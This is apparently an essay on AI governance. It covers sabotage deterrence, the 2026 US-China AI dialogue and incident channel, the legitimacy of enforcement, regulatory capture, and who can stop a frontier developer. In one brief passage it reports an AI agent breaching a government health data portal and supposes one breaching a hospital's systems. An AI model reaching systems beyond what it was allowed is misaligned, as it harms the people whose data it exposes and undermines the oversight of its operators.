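Trade penalties may mean little to a state that expects AI to make it dominant. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state which tries to gain control through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists to some extent.

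This kind of deterrence needs no treaty and applies most strongly to whoever is ahead. The first objection is that sabotaging a nuclear power's most valuable laboratories could start a war, and the victim might not believe the attacker would stop there. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but here a government would have to strike before any attack, based on intelligence about a rival's research.

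It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. AI improves gradually, and no obvious event separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. A government that draws its red line too early has to start a conflict over routine research or admit it was bluffing. If it draws the line too late, it may no longer be able to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise these dangers and want states to make their intentions clearer in advance. That would help, but a leader that fears sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress, which would make everyone's red lines harder to apply.

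The threat of sabotage may be more useful as a reason to negotiate. A state that wants to avoid being sabotaged can show its rivals that it isn't trying to dominate, and inspections are the most convincing way to do that.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In a tense period, a government could mistake an accident for sabotage. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American AI agent breached a Chinese hospital's systems during a crisis, Chinese officials would need to learn quickly that the US government had not ordered it.

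At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and promised the exchange in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Mint reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American choice of words.

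Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders would advance the dialogue when they met again in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists his aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, two days before the meeting, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

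Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made by AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November.

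The pledge is shallow by the standard of Downs et al., because neither government had said it wanted AI to launch major operations alone, and "major" has no public definition. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition, in which the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

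The incident channel fits the view of Chayes and Chayes better, since it deals with unintended breaches. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when to warn each other. The United States has no such federal law for frontier developers, so US officials might have nothing to pass on until a company chose to tell them. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, which would make the channel more useful without any further agreement with China.

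## Legitimacy and whether enforcement lasts

Fines, stop orders and treaties can take years to change how developers behave, so they have to outlast the officials who introduce them. They are more likely to last if they are legitimate, meaning that the people they bind and affect accept the rule-maker's right to impose them. People obey a legitimate rule more readily, and others help to enforce it, as when engineers report violations, judges uphold penalties and the next government keeps the rule. A rule that depends on one president's signature can disappear quickly. President Trump revoked the main Biden-era order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

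### Why people obey rules they could break

In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about their dealings with the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. He interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who considered the authorities legitimate broke fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

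Tyler relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that researchers had not yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more.

There is less evidence on companies. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found in the 1990s that Australian nursing homes tended to comply better after inspectors had treated their managers as trustworthy. But a nursing home can't earn billions by breaking a rule, as a leading AI developer might. Legitimacy probably affects the developer mainly through other people, such as the engineers who would have to carry out a violation and the judges who would hear an appeal.

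The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who decides, as when people accept a tax because their elected representatives voted for it. Output legitimacy comes from results. An unelected central bank, for example, earns much of its legitimacy by keeping prices stable. AI safety rules have trouble earning output legitimacy because nobody can see a catastrophe that didn't happen, while customers notice a delayed product immediately. Regulators therefore need to pay particular attention to who decides and how.

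### Five tests of a rule

These ideas suggest five practical questions about any rule for AI developers:

- **Legal authority:** Does the law clearly give the rule-maker this power?
- **Published reasons:** Can outsiders read why the rule-maker acted?
- **Equal treatment:** Do rivals that create the same danger face the same rule?
- **Appeal:** Can someone independent overturn a mistake?
- **Voice:** Can the people affected influence the rule before it takes effect?

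| Test | The June 2026 order | Company pledges | Rules made by a few states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Disputed | Not needed, since a company binds only itself | Clear for states that consent |
| Published reasons | Only partial, and after the event | Often, in the company's own words | Varies |
| Equal treatment | Doubtful | No, since each company sets its own rules | Often favours the authors |
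| Appeal | Very limited | None for outsiders | Rare |
| Voice | None | Only if the company invites it | Little for other states |

The June order, which made Anthropic withdraw two models, does badly on all five tests. The Commerce Department never published its letter, so other developers couldn't learn what would prompt a similar one. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, though a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

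Officials had a reasonable excuse for some of this. They believed the danger was urgent, and a full explanation might have shown attackers how to get around the model's safeguards. But they could have published a summary once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Without one, outsiders can't judge whether the order prevented any harm, so the order can't easily gain output legitimacy either.

#### How one researcher rated voluntary commitments

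In a paper published in April 2026, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, including the EU AI Act, American regulation of medical devices and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. He asked the same six questions about each and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. Voluntary commitments did worst, failing on four:

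- **Legitimacy:** Nobody elected by the public authorised the companies to set these rules.
- **Accountability:** No outside body can make a company justify its decisions or punish it for bad ones.
- **Non-domination:** People whom a company's decisions affect can't effectively challenge them.
- **Institutional resilience:** Nothing takes over if a company's own safety governance breaks down.

He rated the commitments strained on the other two questions, corrigibility and subsidiarity. Corrigibility here means that someone can correct or stop a system. Companies have delayed their own models, but in his view no institution could make them do so. Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them effectively. By comparison, he rated the EU AI Act strained on three questions and failing on none.

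Rost made all the ratings himself, using his own framework. He published his criteria, so others can check his reasoning, and he acknowledged that a reviewer could reasonably rate corrigibility as failing or leave out subsidiarity. The legitimacy rating follows almost directly from his criteria, under which an arrangement fails if it exercises something like government power without democratic authority. Anyone who thinks a safety pledge is just a company managing its own product would deny that it exercises such power.

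Some of the evidence is also out of date. Rost wrote that companies' own reports were the only source of accountability, but METR's staff can now examine Anthropic from the inside. This wouldn't change the rating, because Rost's criteria for accountability require all three of information, debate and consequences, and METR can't punish Anthropic.

#### When a company drafts the law

Companies also write rules for legislators to adopt. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the Center couldn't block a release, and that a developer could release its model if the Center missed a deadline. OpenAI also left "severe risk" undefined, although several of the proposed duties depend on the term.

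A law can be legitimate even if a company wrote the first draft. If Congress passed OpenAI's framework, it would have clear legal authority, and legislators could add whatever was missing. Khan's concern is that legislators need enough expertise of their own to do more than approve a company's draft. Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published a proposal that would let the government block or reverse unsafe releases, so legislators at least had competing drafts to compare.

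#### Rules that a few states make for the rest

US restrictions on chip exports affect data centres in Malaysia, whose citizens can't vote in American elections. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits for frontier AI, they might use chips and trade to impose them on everyone else. Other governments could reasonably suspect that the two countries were protecting their lead.

Nuclear rules have a similar problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Rost nevertheless rates the legitimacy of the inspection system as adequate, because nearly every country has consented to it in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. But a member can leave the treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to advanced models or chips to countries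 that accept inspections.

Bank regulation is a less unequal example. The Basel Committee sets standards that national authorities apply to their own banks, and many countries outside the committee have adopted them. The committee originally represented a small group of mostly rich countries, but in 2009 it admitted others, including China, India and Brazil. A few states can therefore write a rule and later give other countries a say in it, though they have less reason to do so if the rule protects their advantage.

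### When developers shape the rules to keep competitors out

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is common. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists, while the rule costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting.

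An expensive rule could favour leading AI developers. Suppose audits and evaluations cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company earning $60 billion, but 20 percent for a challenger earning $100 million. The larger company could support the rule out of concern for safety and still benefit from the burden on its rival.

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson made this accusation in September 2026, a few days after Anthropic called for a slower pace and an antitrust waiver. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He presented this as his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also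 objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest too.

Ferguson's own account of the market suggests no such moat exists yet. In August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (see Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, power and construction. He also seems to object to new rules rather than to enforcement, since he has opened an investigation into several AI companies under existing law.

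Legislators can make rules less likely to shield incumbents from competition by exempting small developers. The extra duties in New York's RAISE Act start at $500 million in revenue, so the challenger in the example would avoid them. Khan warns that the cost of audits and evaluations could still hold back start-ups when they reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is and who pays.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests further protections. Former officials would have to wait before joining a laboratory, regulators would disclose private meetings with companies, and the government would employ enough specialists to check developers' claims. Grants and free compliance tools would help smaller organisations. However, experts may refuse government jobs if the waiting period stops them from returning to industry. Khan emphasises public consultation before regulators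 change binding rules, which makes it harder for one company to arrange a change quietly.

### When the enforcer abuses its power

Mehta also describes the opposite danger, a regulator that becomes powerful enough to abuse developers. His July 2026 paper proposes an early-warning system in which laboratories would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse. Safety requirements would tighten when AI capabilities advanced faster. A government could use the same reports to find capabilities it wanted for itself. It could also make laboratories cooperate with intelligence agencies, demand secret access to their models, or punish companies that had fallen out of favour.

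Mehta notes that a government could inherit a voluntary reporting system and turn it into a tool of coercion without changing its structure. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this concern credible. A federal judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though an appeals court rejected the retaliation claim in a related case.

His safeguards would limit both the information that officials receive and what they can do with it:

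- Reports would leave out model weights and user data, and officials who used them for another purpose would face penalties.
- A board that included laboratories and civil society groups would oversee the system and publish reports on how officials used the data.
- Courts could review the most important decisions.
- The system would expire unless legislators renewed it.

Each of these safeguards could also weaken enforcement. A regulator that can't examine a model's weights may have to trust the developer's tests. If the system needs regular renewal, its opponents only have to block one vote to end it. A company could keep selling a dangerous model during a long appeal, or lose a lot of money while waiting for a court to cancel a mistaken order.

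Officials could solve much of the last problem by halting a release for only a short time. The order would lapse unless an independent body extended it after hearing the developer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with a fast right of appeal and a published reason whenever someone overrides the stop. A temporary order would have met several of the tests that the June order failed, while still letting the government act quickly.

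Safeguards against regulatory capture can conflict with safeguards against government coercion. Giving laboratories seats on an oversight board protects them from coercion by officials, but it also gives them another way to influence the rules. Publishing the reasons for decisions and using independent experts are better safeguards because they expose a regulator that favours a company as well as one that persecutes it.

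### Who can stop a developer

Giving several people the power to refuse also protects against an abusive or captured regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to show who can stop a frontier system by providing four things: the name of the person who decides, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A power that nobody has tried to use may not work. Three of the four authors develop tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea, but these requirements are still useful.

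| Who | What they can refuse | How real the veto is |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | A release, or the chief executive's continued employment | Legally strong, but OpenAI's board failed to make its decision last in 2023 |
| Outside evaluators | Their endorsement | They can warn the public but can't stop a release |
| Investors | New money | Strong if the company needs cash and others refuse too |
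| Customers | Their own purchases | Strong over their own use, weak over development |
| Governments | Permission to sell or export | The US government used it in June 2026, and the models went offline within hours |

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and its main investor, Microsoft, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal authority to remove him, but their brief explanation gave staff and investors no reason to support them. The board committees that companies promised in the White House Accord could face the same difficulty if they tried to stop a valuable model.

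Investors have less power than their wealth suggests. A pension fund that sells its shares transfers them to another investor without taking money from the company. The fund has more influence when a developer needs new capital, but its returns may then depend on the developer moving quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. A company with commitments that large needs revenue to pay for them, so its investors have reason to dislike a pause.

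Customers can do more within their own organisations. A hospital can authorise a named doctor to overrule a model, and it can refuse to buy from a developer that won't explain its safety decisions. But the developer can sell to someone else, and customers don't always use their power to make AI safer. The Pentagon, for example, punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions.

Of these vetoes, only the government's has publicly taken a leading model away from all its users, and the government did so through an order of doubtful legitimacy. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose another veto, inside the laboratories. A supervisor, paid from a pool funded by every laboratory, could stop certain training runs and releases. The arrangement would start with a contract that took effect only when enough laboratories had signed, so that no company bore the cost alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that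 a laboratory could withdraw when a stop became too expensive, and that lasting oversight would need a law.

A legal power is useless if regulators don't dare to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### What voters want

Public support can help a regulator act against a popular company and can discourage the next government from repealing a rule. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But people find it easy to support safety in general, and the question didn't ask them to accept a particular loss, such as no longer having a model they used every day.

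The elections of November 2026 showed voters' views on data centres more clearly than their views on AI models. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Many were worried about electricity bills and water, which a law on frontier models wouldn't affect, and may have had no opinion about safety audits.

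A voter may care about several issues but choose a candidate mainly for one, so two polls that seem to disagree about how much AI mattered can both be right. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI drove only 1 percent of votes, the lowest share of any issue it listed. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor", according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

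Campaign spending is an equally poor guide. Leading the Future, a fund that supports a single national standard, lost the only competitive race it entered, but one defeat is weak evidence about the whole country. Campaigns and outside groups also spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres. Nearly all of these advertisements were negative, and they may have created some of the opposition that the exit polls measured.

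*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both the Senate and the House from January. Trump can still veto their bills. If few people vote based on AI policy, a politician can oppose a popular AI rule without losing many votes, while the companies it would bind follow every amendment. A rule would be more likely to last if both parties supported it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek panel that Democrats and Republicans had voted much alike in the places that restricted data centres. Nobody has yet tested whether they would also agree on a rule that took a widely used model offline.
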